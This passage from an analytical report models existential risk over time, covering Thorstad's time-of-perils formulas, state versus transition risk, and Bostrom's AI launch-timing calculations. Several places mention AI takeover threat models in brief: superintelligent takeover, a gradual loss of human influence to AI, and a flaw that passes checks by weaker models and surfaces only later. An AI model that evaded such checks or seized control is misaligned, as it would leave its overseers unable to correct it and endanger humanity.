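Bostrom expects competition between AI developers to prevent endless delay in most cases. The danger is greater if a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. A global halt of the sort MIRI now favours might well need such a body. Rules that allowed development once it met safety standards might avoid the problem in theory, but Bostrom thinks it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

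The apparatus that enforces a halt might itself push the world towards totalitarian rule, perhaps permanently. If a halt removed all risk from AI but carried a 0.05% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 5% after a century and 39% after a thousand years. An endless halt would therefore fail the declining-hazard standard too.

People can avoid much of this difficulty by asking separately whether the danger is over and whether to lift a particular measure. A halt is worth continuing as long as another year of it lowers total future risk by more than it adds. Suppose safety research during the halt at first makes an eventual restart one percentage point safer each year, but the yearly gain later shrinks to 0.02 points. If the halt itself adds 0.05 points of risk a year, it should have ended by then, even if the restart is still risky and the acute risk period is far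 from over. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly compares the risk from deploying AGI with the background risk of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The safe-state standard is easier to use here because it can come with a time limit. If people allot a total risk of 1% to a stable period of fifty years, they can accept a constant hazard rate of about 1 in 5,000 a year and relax any emergency measures they don't need to keep the rate that low. They would then have time to look for ways to reduce risk further. If they had found none after fifty years and wanted another fifty at the same rate, the second 1% would count against the same long-term risk budget as the first.

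## How short the danger must be and how far it must drop

The benefit of surviving a dangerous century depends on how dangerous the later ones are. If the danger stays at the same level, people who survive one such century will probably succumb to another soon afterwards. Thorstad finds that if existential risk is high today, making this century safer has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low.

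### If the risk never changes

He starts with what he calls the Simple Model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, though Adamczewski has since said that the model is Ord's and that his own contribution was mostly to explain it. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r. A catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is then

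v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The benefit is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a shorter expected future to save. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

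Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human life. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would therefore be worth a trillionth of v, which might be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

Thorstad then tests whether other assumptions could make safety work more valuable when risk is high. If later centuries are better than this one, the benefit of safety work grows, but it grows most when risk is low. For example, if the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 49,950v when it is 0.2%. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts risk in every future century at once. With a starting risk of 20%, a 10% cut in all centuries is worth only five-ninths of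 v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v.

### A dangerous period followed by a safer one

The assumption that makes the biggest difference is that the danger ends. In Thorstad's time-of-perils model, humanity faces a high risk r for N centuries and a lower risk rₗ in every century after that. Let V_SAFE be the value of the future once the dangerous period is over, which is v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

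fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_SAFE.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it cannot exceed fv. The second term can be much larger. The safety work adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries and reaching a future worth V_SAFE.

Thorstad calculates the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the perils is 20% per century:

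| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

For two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the paper's text gives 160 centuries, but the formula and table give 16. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the benefit is about 0.1v whatever happens afterwards, the same as in the Simple Model. If the later risk is 1%, even a very short dangerous period leaves a benefit of only 1.6v. So Thorstad concludes that the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low.

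He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving it, and it makes sense to put a lot of effort into staying alive. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Under Thorstad's formula, pessimism about risk raises the value of reducing it when the danger is brief, although he often finds the opposite. Suppose the risk after the dangerous period is 0.1% per century. If the danger lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth about eight times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk. If it lasts fifty centuries, removing a tenth of the 20% risk is worth about an eighth as much.

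In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant asked why people who care about the long-term future, but are very pessimistic about alignment, don't give up AI safety work and donate to a malaria charity. If they think the danger will last for many centuries, the formula supports the challenge. But if they expect one dangerous century followed by safety, the benefit of removing a given fraction of the risk grows in proportion to the risk, so their pessimism is a reason to continue the safety work.

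### If the later risk keeps falling

Thorstad's later risk rₗ is constant, so the world in his model might meet the safe-state standard but never meets the declining-hazard standard. The comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests combining a time of perils with a later risk that keeps falling. The calculations below, which are new to this report, do this with Thorstad's formula. They stop after 10,000 centuries because, without a cutoff, the value of the future would be infinite if humanity had some chance of surviving forever and every century were worth v.

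Suppose the risk is 20% in each of two dangerous centuries and then drops to 1%. If it stays at 1%, V_SAFE is about 99v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.6v. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century after reaching 1%, as in Ord's example, V_SAFE is about 9,050v and the same cut is worth about 145v. A constant later risk would have to be about 1 in 49,000 per century, nearly 500 times lower than 1%, to match that.

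Most of this advantage comes from the distant future. Over the first hundred centuries after the perils, the benefit is about 1.0v if the risk stays constant and about 1.5v if it keeps falling. Someone who looked only 10,000 years ahead would therefore care much more about shortening the perils than about whether the risk fell afterwards.

The risk doesn't have to drop suddenly. Suppose it starts at 20% this century and falls by a tenth each century. It stays above 1% for 29 centuries, and humanity has only about a 12% chance of surviving in the long run. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 30v over 10,000 centuries, compared with at most 3v in Thorstad's table for twenty dangerous centuries. His values are lower because the risk stays at 20% for all twenty centuries, whereas the cumulative hazard on the falling path is about 2.1, equivalent to nine or ten centuries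 at 20%. A long dangerous period can therefore still be worth getting through if its cumulative hazard is not too large.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the same model to more complicated patterns of risk and to safety measures whose effects last for different lengths of time. Anyone using the extended model still has to justify the pattern of risk they assume. Thorstad thinks that a steady decline in risk needs the same kind of defence as a sudden drop. If technology causes most existential risk, and technology is advancing quickly, anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why.

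### Risk per century and risk over all time

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. One estimate it criticizes is from Bostrom's 2013 paper, in an example where a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, for a total of about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives.

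The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad thinks it makes the task look much easier than it is. The reduction has to apply to the total risk over a billion years. If the risk is the same every century, it must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. (The paper gives 1.6 in a million.) Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% this century, which is about 100,000 times higher. A tiny reduction in total risk could therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, including in distant centuries that people today can hardly influence.

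The difficulty mostly disappears if the future has two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. People could then achieve Bostrom's reduction by raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01%, without doing anything about later centuries. But this assumes that the distant future already has some chance of being safe, and even a 0.01% chance is a strong assumption. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be about one in a million.

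The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after people have dealt with one threat. In his example, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years unless a biological catastrophe intervened. On their highest estimate of the biological risk, about 2% per century, the programme would save a year of life for about 13 cents.

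Thorstad repeated the calculation with a total existential risk of 20% per century. The cost rose to $50 per year of life, because people saved from a biological catastrophe would probably soon die in some other one. It rose again to $250 when he assumed that the programme lowered the biological risk for only one century. He compares this with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. (The third mistake concerns the size of future populations, which affects how much is at stake but not how risk changes over time.)

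Background risk also matters for a claim that the acute AI risk period has ended. Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next century, out of a total of one in six. If the total stayed at one in six every century, the future would be worth 5v under the Simple Model. If AI risk disappeared and all the other risks stayed the same, the total would be about one in fifteen, and the future would be worth 14v. That is nearly three times as much, but the future would still be short. To secure a long one, people would have to reduce the other risks too, with or without AI's help.

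### What past risk suggests about later risk

People who believe that risk is high today still have to decide how likely it is to fall. Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe this century really is about 20%. There are then three simple possibilities for the past and the future. Risk may always have been this high, and may stay high. It may have been low in the past, have risen recently, and now stay high. Or it may have been low, have risen, and be about to fall again, as in a time of perils. (A fourth possibility is that the high estimates for this century are wrong, in which case there is no high risk to fall.)

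The first possibility is very hard to believe, because at 20% risk per century, humanity would have had about a one-in-five-billion chance of surviving the hundred centuries since farming began. The remaining two both involve an unusual recent rise in risk. Defenders of the time of perils can therefore argue that it is surprising mostly because of this rise, which their opponents in this debate also accept. If so, a lack of strong arguments for a later fall would not by itself justify giving the time of perils a tiny probability.

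Whether this works depends on how risk changes. If it changes rarely and in sudden steps, the most natural forecast just after a step is that the new level will last. A rising trend also points to continued danger. If risk instead swings between high and low, humanity's long history of low risk suggests that the swings are slow, so the high phase could last a long time too. Only some versions of the time of perils would allow a long future, because the danger has to be short and the later risk has to stay very low. These replies make continued danger more likely than the simple list suggests, but they hardly justify near-certainty.

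A person's risk of dying can jump when they catch a dangerous infection or play Russian roulette, and if they survive, it usually returns to roughly its previous level. It rarely stays at one in five for long or ends up far below where it started. By analogy, a return to humanity's old level of risk seems more plausible than a fall to an unprecedentedly low level.

Risk would only need to return to its old level to produce a large benefit in Thorstad's model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that natural extinction risk is likely below 1 in 870,000 a year (about 0.011% per century), based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, or below 1 in 87,000 a year (about 0.11% per century), based on *Homo sapiens* alone. If the perils lasted two centuries and risk then fell to the lower ceiling, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 140v. If risk fell only to the higher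 ceiling, the same cut would be worth about 14v. Both levels are too high to keep total risk within 1% over a million years, but either would make this century's safety far more valuable than in the Simple Model.

One weakness of the comparison with illness is that a patient recovers because the infection goes away, but people will not forget how to build dangerous technologies. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours, so the usual reason for thinking that risk is high now might suggest that it will be even higher later. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to think that people will learn to manage these technologies faster than they invent new ones.

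### Acting on a modest chance of safety

Many of Thorstad's critics think they can avoid most of this dispute. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. He thinks someone would have to show that a time of perils is vanishingly unlikely to rule that out.

We can test this with Thorstad's formula. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to a time of perils, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and 99% to the Simple Model, with a constant risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, so the expected benefit is about 1.7v, almost all of it from the time of perils. If they instead give the time of perils a probability of 1 in 100,000, it adds almost nothing. But if the later risk were one in ten million per century,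 the benefit in a time of perils would be about 160,000v, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of that is worth 1.6v.

A small probability may be enough if it shrinks more slowly than the possible future grows. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that it does. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would avoid all others until it reached near-zero risk. Together these make preventing a catastrophe about a hundred times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. That reduction hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, a figure the blogger takes from Bostrom.

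Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), where he calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks the versions of the time of perils behind the highest estimates combine four strong claims: that risk is 10 to 20% this century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

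Thorstad also points out that anyone can invent unlikely futures with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very improbable because there are so many alternatives. The time of perils is less arbitrary than the time of carols, since people have proposed specific reasons for risk to fall. Thorstad's main point is that its probability should depend on how good those reasons are.

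In a reply to the post, Yetter-Chappell objected that Thorstad was treating his own starting probabilities as the default and expecting everyone else to argue against them. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, such as what he takes to be Thorstad's near-certainty that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. He also cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that civilisation will become stable if it survives the next few centuries. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state in which existential risk approaches zero, so on his view nobody needs to rely on tiny probabilities.

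Other estimates fall between Shulman's and Thorstad's. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. *Charting the precipice*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is more sceptical. It lists 18 premises that might be needed for a strong version of the hypothesis in which aligned AI ends the perils, and it considers a probability below 1% reasonable for the whole case. The premises include moral claims, such as that the future will be good, as well as claims about risk.

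The list of 18 premises is useful for seeing how the hypothesis could fail, but it does not establish that the hypothesis is very unlikely. If all 18 were necessary and each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, their combined probability would be 1.8%. At 90% each, it would be 15%. Rethink Priorities says that some premises may be unnecessary, which would raise the probability further.

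For the benefit to be large, the modest probability must also be the probability that the world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that risk is 20% in every century and an even chance that it is 0.1% in every century. The expected future is long because of the safe possibility, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 0.1v in either case, and so 0.1v overall. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of surviving the century would give about 5v, which is fifty times too much, because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other.

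Reducing near-term risk must also make humanity more likely to reach the safe period. In Mathers's discussion, Vasco Grilo said he knew of no detailed model of how much it does. Perhaps the easiest way to lower the chance of extinction in one year is to delay it until the next. Thorstad's formula assumes that people who avoid a catastrophe this century face no extra risk next century. If many averted catastrophes are only postponed, the benefit is smaller than in his table.

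Uncertainty about the time of perils also has to be combined with other doubts. In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Thorstad described a strategy of "shedding zeros". Suppose that work on the long-term future looks 10¹⁵ times more valuable than the best alternative. A defender might reduce that advantage by a factor of 10⁸ to account for doubts about future populations, and by another factor of 10⁹ for doubts about the time of perils. Either reduction alone leaves a large advantage, but together they more than eliminate it. These factors are only illustrative, and someone who gave the time of perils a 10% probability would reduce the advantage by only a factor of 10 on that account.

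The philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more qualified conclusion in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He found that the case for prioritising the long-term future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and is willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. For anyone unwilling to act on such probabilities, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

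*High risk, low reward* argues against relying on greater wisdom, economic growth or space settlement to bring risk down quickly enough. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. His scepticism therefore doesn't cover the mechanism that many people who expect a short AI risk period rely on.

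## Separating one-off dangers from continuing ones

Thorstad's models give every century its own risk. That works well for asteroids, which could strike an inhabited planet in any century. It works less well for AI if most of the risk comes from a single event, such as handing power to systems that people can no longer overrule, because the risk then depends less on the date than on whether that event is over.

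Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A *state risk* accrues for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the longer a soldier keeps his head above a parapet, the more likely he is to be shot. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. The danger of crossing a minefield ends on the far side, though running twice as fast doesn't halve it.

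Suppose humanity faces one transition that has a probability p of causing an existential catastrophe, along with state risks that have a combined hazard rate h(t). The long-run survival probability is then

S∞ = (1 − p) × exp(−∫₀^∞ h(t) dt).

A transition with a 10% risk adds about 0.105 to the cumulative hazard, once. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds the same amount in 105 years, and again in every later 105 years. People can therefore put a transition risk behind them, however large it was, by getting through it. They have to keep pushing a state risk down for as long as the state lasts, or else bring the state to an end. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat the two kinds of risk separately in their growth model.)

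### One attempt at an unknown date

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compared humanity to sailors who need to put up a sail just once. The attempt carries a 50% risk of disaster, and the sailors face essentially no other danger, but they have no idea in which century they will try.

Cotton-Barratt used Laplace's rule of succession to spread the attempt over time. The rule estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened. If something has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. He started counting a century ago, so n is 1 and the chance of an attempt in the coming century is 1/3. The risk is half of that, or about 17%. If N more centuries pass without an attempt, the chance of one in the century after that is 1/(N + 3).

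Multiplying these chances together gives a probability of 2/(N + 2) that nobody has tried after N centuries. The total risk up to then is half the probability that somebody has tried, which is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

| Centuries from now | Chance that nobody has tried yet | Total risk so far | Risk in the next century, if nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
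| 10 | 16.7% | 41.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 49.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 49.9% | 0.05% |

Total risk never exceeds one half, so the sailors have an even chance of an indefinitely long future. But a forecaster today could not say which century the danger will end in. The forecast risk is about 17% for the first century, 8% for the second, 5% for the third, and still about 0.01% for the hundred-and-first. Thorstad's short dangerous period and steep drop do not appear in these figures, even though each possible history contains both. Cotton-Barratt concluded that in cases like this, people should argue about the risk per transition instead of the risk per century.

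The last column shows a problem with judging safety by the hazard rate. After a hundred centuries of waiting, the sailors face a risk of about 0.5% in the next century, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. That would meet many safe-state standards, and the rate is still falling. Yet their total future risk remains 50%, because they still have to put up the sail. If they had already put it up and survived, their future risk would be zero.

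### Dangers that remain after the change

The pseudonymous forum writer titotal thought the sail metaphor obscured more than it revealed. Society has always been moving from one state to another, so anyone who expects risk to fall sharply after a particular transition has to explain why that one is different. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left a lasting danger that rises and falls with geopolitics. titotal saw no reason future technologies would be different, and thought state risk had only grown as technology advanced.

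Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, but thought that most AI risk is transition risk. He also accepted that the metaphor, which was meant to change what people argue about, gives no reason to expect a large drop. He allowed for mixed cases, such as a sailor who might be exposed to freak waves for as long as it takes to put up the sail.

He then argued more generally that humanity is very unlikely to have an enormous future unless some achievable arrangement of society would make risk very low. If such an arrangement exists, humanity's prospects depend on whether people can reach it before a catastrophe. He expected them to put significant effort into searching for it, and so to have a nontrivial chance of success. His intuition that such arrangements exist came partly from error-correcting codes, which let a message survive damage to some of its parts.

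titotal objected that this was too "all or nothing", and asked why society might not settle at a state risk of around 1%. Cotton-Barratt replied that it totally might. The future would then probably not be very large, though it could still be decently large compared with the world today. But someone who values enormous futures should care about whether there is any chance of reaching a much safer arrangement, even if settling at 1% is more likely.

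This reply is useful for deciding whether safety work is worthwhile, but much less useful for deciding whether the danger is over, because we could have a chance of eventually reaching a safe arrangement while still living in an unsafe one. If AI risk settled at 1% per century, the dramatic part of the transition would be over, but a constant risk would still not meet the declining-hazard standard.

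Even the nuclear example is disputed. A third participant argued that nuclear risk looks like a transition over a long enough period, because the area the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk and greater wealth has made societies more resilient. They put the current risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000 per century, which is more than a million times higher per year. His figure also covers collapses that people survive, but that explains only part of the gap. After eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, people still disagree about whether the danger is negligible.

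### Which AI dangers would end

The handover of power to superhuman systems is the strongest candidate for a transition. The EA Forum's entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that risk would rise sharply when somebody created a superintelligent system, and would then probably stop accumulating, either because a catastrophe had happened or because the system could prevent all later ones.

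Much of that conclusion follows from the paper's definitions and assumptions. The paper defines an aligned superintelligence as one that poses no existential risk, and assumes it would be powerful enough to remove the other risks. A real system might be safe at first and become dangerous later, or its owners might not use it to protect everyone else. Bostrom was more cautious in 2014, saying that creating superintelligence might be a transition risk if it happened quickly. If it took decades, people would be exposed to many other dangers during that time.

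**Misuse** could continue long after a safe handover, because capabilities spread. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So a dangerous task that only a few companies and governments can afford today might be affordable to almost anyone in a decade, unless safeguards or better defences prevent it.

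Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled what happens as such a capability spreads. Let E be the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

The hazard rate is about E × P, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Doubling the number of capable actors therefore halves the median survival time, even if none of them becomes more dangerous.

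Sotos estimated that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological weapon, he based a rough estimate on the number of people who publish research on genetic techniques. About 180,000 names appeared on at least five papers between 2008 and 2015. If each of those people had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be about 390 years, or about 110 years if their number grew by 2% a year. To keep the total risk within 1% over a century, each person's yearly chance could be no higher than about 1 in 1.8 billion, even if their number did not grow.

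The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that every attempt succeeds and that civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate with other stars, which is not quite the same as an existential catastrophe. The number of published researchers is also only a crude stand-in for the number of people who could build and release a weapon. Still, the model helps identify what would have to change for the danger to shrink. Better defences lower E because fewer actors can get past them. AI could raise E by giving more people the necessary skills, and Sotos noted that machine intelligences able to end civilisation would themselves count. Good behaviour on average offers little reassurance, since a single capable actor determined to end civilisation would be enough.

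**Competition between states** is also a continuing danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that countries secure domestic supplies of AI chips and drones, and says that all countries have an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. These tasks have no obvious end date, so a country that kept its rivals and terrorists in check this year would have to do so again next year.

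A transition can also create a state risk of this kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Inventing it might harm nobody, but humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten such wars. The danger would last until people stopped fighting wars or made them less deadly.

**Gradual damage to society** is harder to classify. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI-related disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a fairly modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

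Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has polluted public debate, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens ever more closely, which erodes trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. This thought experiment shows that such a path is coherent, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability or say how much damage would be too much.

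These two types describe how a catastrophe happens, so they don't exactly match transition and state risks. A nuclear war would be a decisive catastrophe, but the risk of one lasts as long as the weapons do. Conversely, disruption from automation might build up for thirty years and then subside as people adapt.

An accumulative danger can also look safe for a long time. Suppose that growing fragility doubles the hazard rate every ten years, starting from 1 in 10,000 a year. Total risk over the first twenty years is only about 0.4%, but it reaches 4% after fifty years and 77% after a hundred. Someone who measured the rate in the first decade and assumed it would stay constant would expect a total risk of about 1% over the century. A slow loss of human influence could follow a similar path if people delegated more and more decisions to AI and eventually found that they could not take them back.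 (The danger would then be one of lock-in, an arrangement so stable that it persists almost indefinitely.)

### Weighing a one-off risk against waiting

State risks are a reason to hurry towards a safer condition, while transition risks are often a reason to slow down and prepare. In 2014, Bostrom thought existential state risk was low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little risk of that kind, and that the delay might make later transitions significantly safer.

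*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers a rough guess that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add no more than about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. On these figures, delay would remove more than 300 times as much risk as it added. The strongest argument for hurrying is that an aligned superintelligence might help people survive other risky transitions, such as the development of advanced biotechnology.

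Bostrom's 2026 timing paper reaches very different results because it counts individual deaths. Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. Likewise, most people alive today will die within decades without the medicine that superintelligence might make possible.

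The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculated would maximise the life expectancy of existing people. The initial risk is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and the left-hand column gives the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
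| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits mostly come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The results also depend on how people value time. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, launching at once is optimal in the model, but if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, never launching is optimal.

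The choice of whose deaths to count matters even more. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the 10% row, but the planner cares only about humanity's survival. Suppose also that the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which a successful launch would end. Under Bostrom's formula, the planner should then wait until the launch risk is just under 1%, instead of about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of nine.

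In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that ordinary people also care about things the calculation leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world not ending. Bostrom agreed that they do. He thought concern for children favours a later launch, other things equal, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

The model also assumes that the danger ends after a single launch. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through many incremental advances and deployments, but thinks his main considerations should still apply. They apply only in part if risk continues after the launch. If later AI systems added a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The highest launch risk worth taking, compared with never launching, would fall from 97% to about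 57%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today needs to know whether the danger from AI is one-off or continuing.

### One transition or many

Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, think that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across science and technology may follow human-level AI, rather than a single step change. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. They expect physical and economic limits to slow progress eventually, but nobody knows when.

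Suppose each new generation of models carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and developers produce two generations a year. Total risk is about 33% after ten years and 55% after twenty. If each generation is instead a tenth less risky than the one before, total risk never exceeds about 18%. A long series of transitions can therefore behave like a state risk. Whether it meets the declining-hazard standard depends on how quickly the risk per generation falls.

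Companies now make decisions in a way that fits a series of dangers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's pretraining delay. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Having handled the previous generation did not settle whether the company was ready for the next. Amodei also wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces more capable AI systems.

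This is evidence about how developers see the problem, but it doesn't prove that every generation poses a separate existential risk. Perhaps no model so far could have overpowered humanity, and nearly all the danger will come with the first one that can. In that case, the earlier models would be more like practice runs, and there would still be one main transition, even though the companies had made many separate decisions before it.

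If a safe model can help people check its successor and defend against dangerous models built elsewhere, getting one generation right makes the next less risky. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out a problem with increasing a system's abilities in small steps and having less advanced versions check each one. People can validate their tests only on minds at existing levels of ability, and then have to apply them to more capable ones. A subtle flaw might pass every check and become apparent only once the system was superintelligent.

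Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he expects easier stretches later. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never exactly zero. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

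If they succeeded, the hazard rate from new models might be very low while the agreement held. The parties would still have to consider what would happen when it ended. If they planned to build superintelligence eventually, they would be like Cotton-Barratt's sailors before the attempt, and the low yearly rate would not include most of the risk they still had to take.

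## Whether growing wealth makes risk fall

The declining-hazard standard requires something that keeps pushing the yearly risk down. Growing wealth is the candidate economists have studied most closely. As people get richer, a bigger car or another holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore become willing to give up more consumption for safety. If they do so fast enough, technology will first make the world more dangerous and then, through the wealth it creates, make it safer. This rise and fall in risk is called the *existential risk Kuznets curve*.

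### The environmental curve

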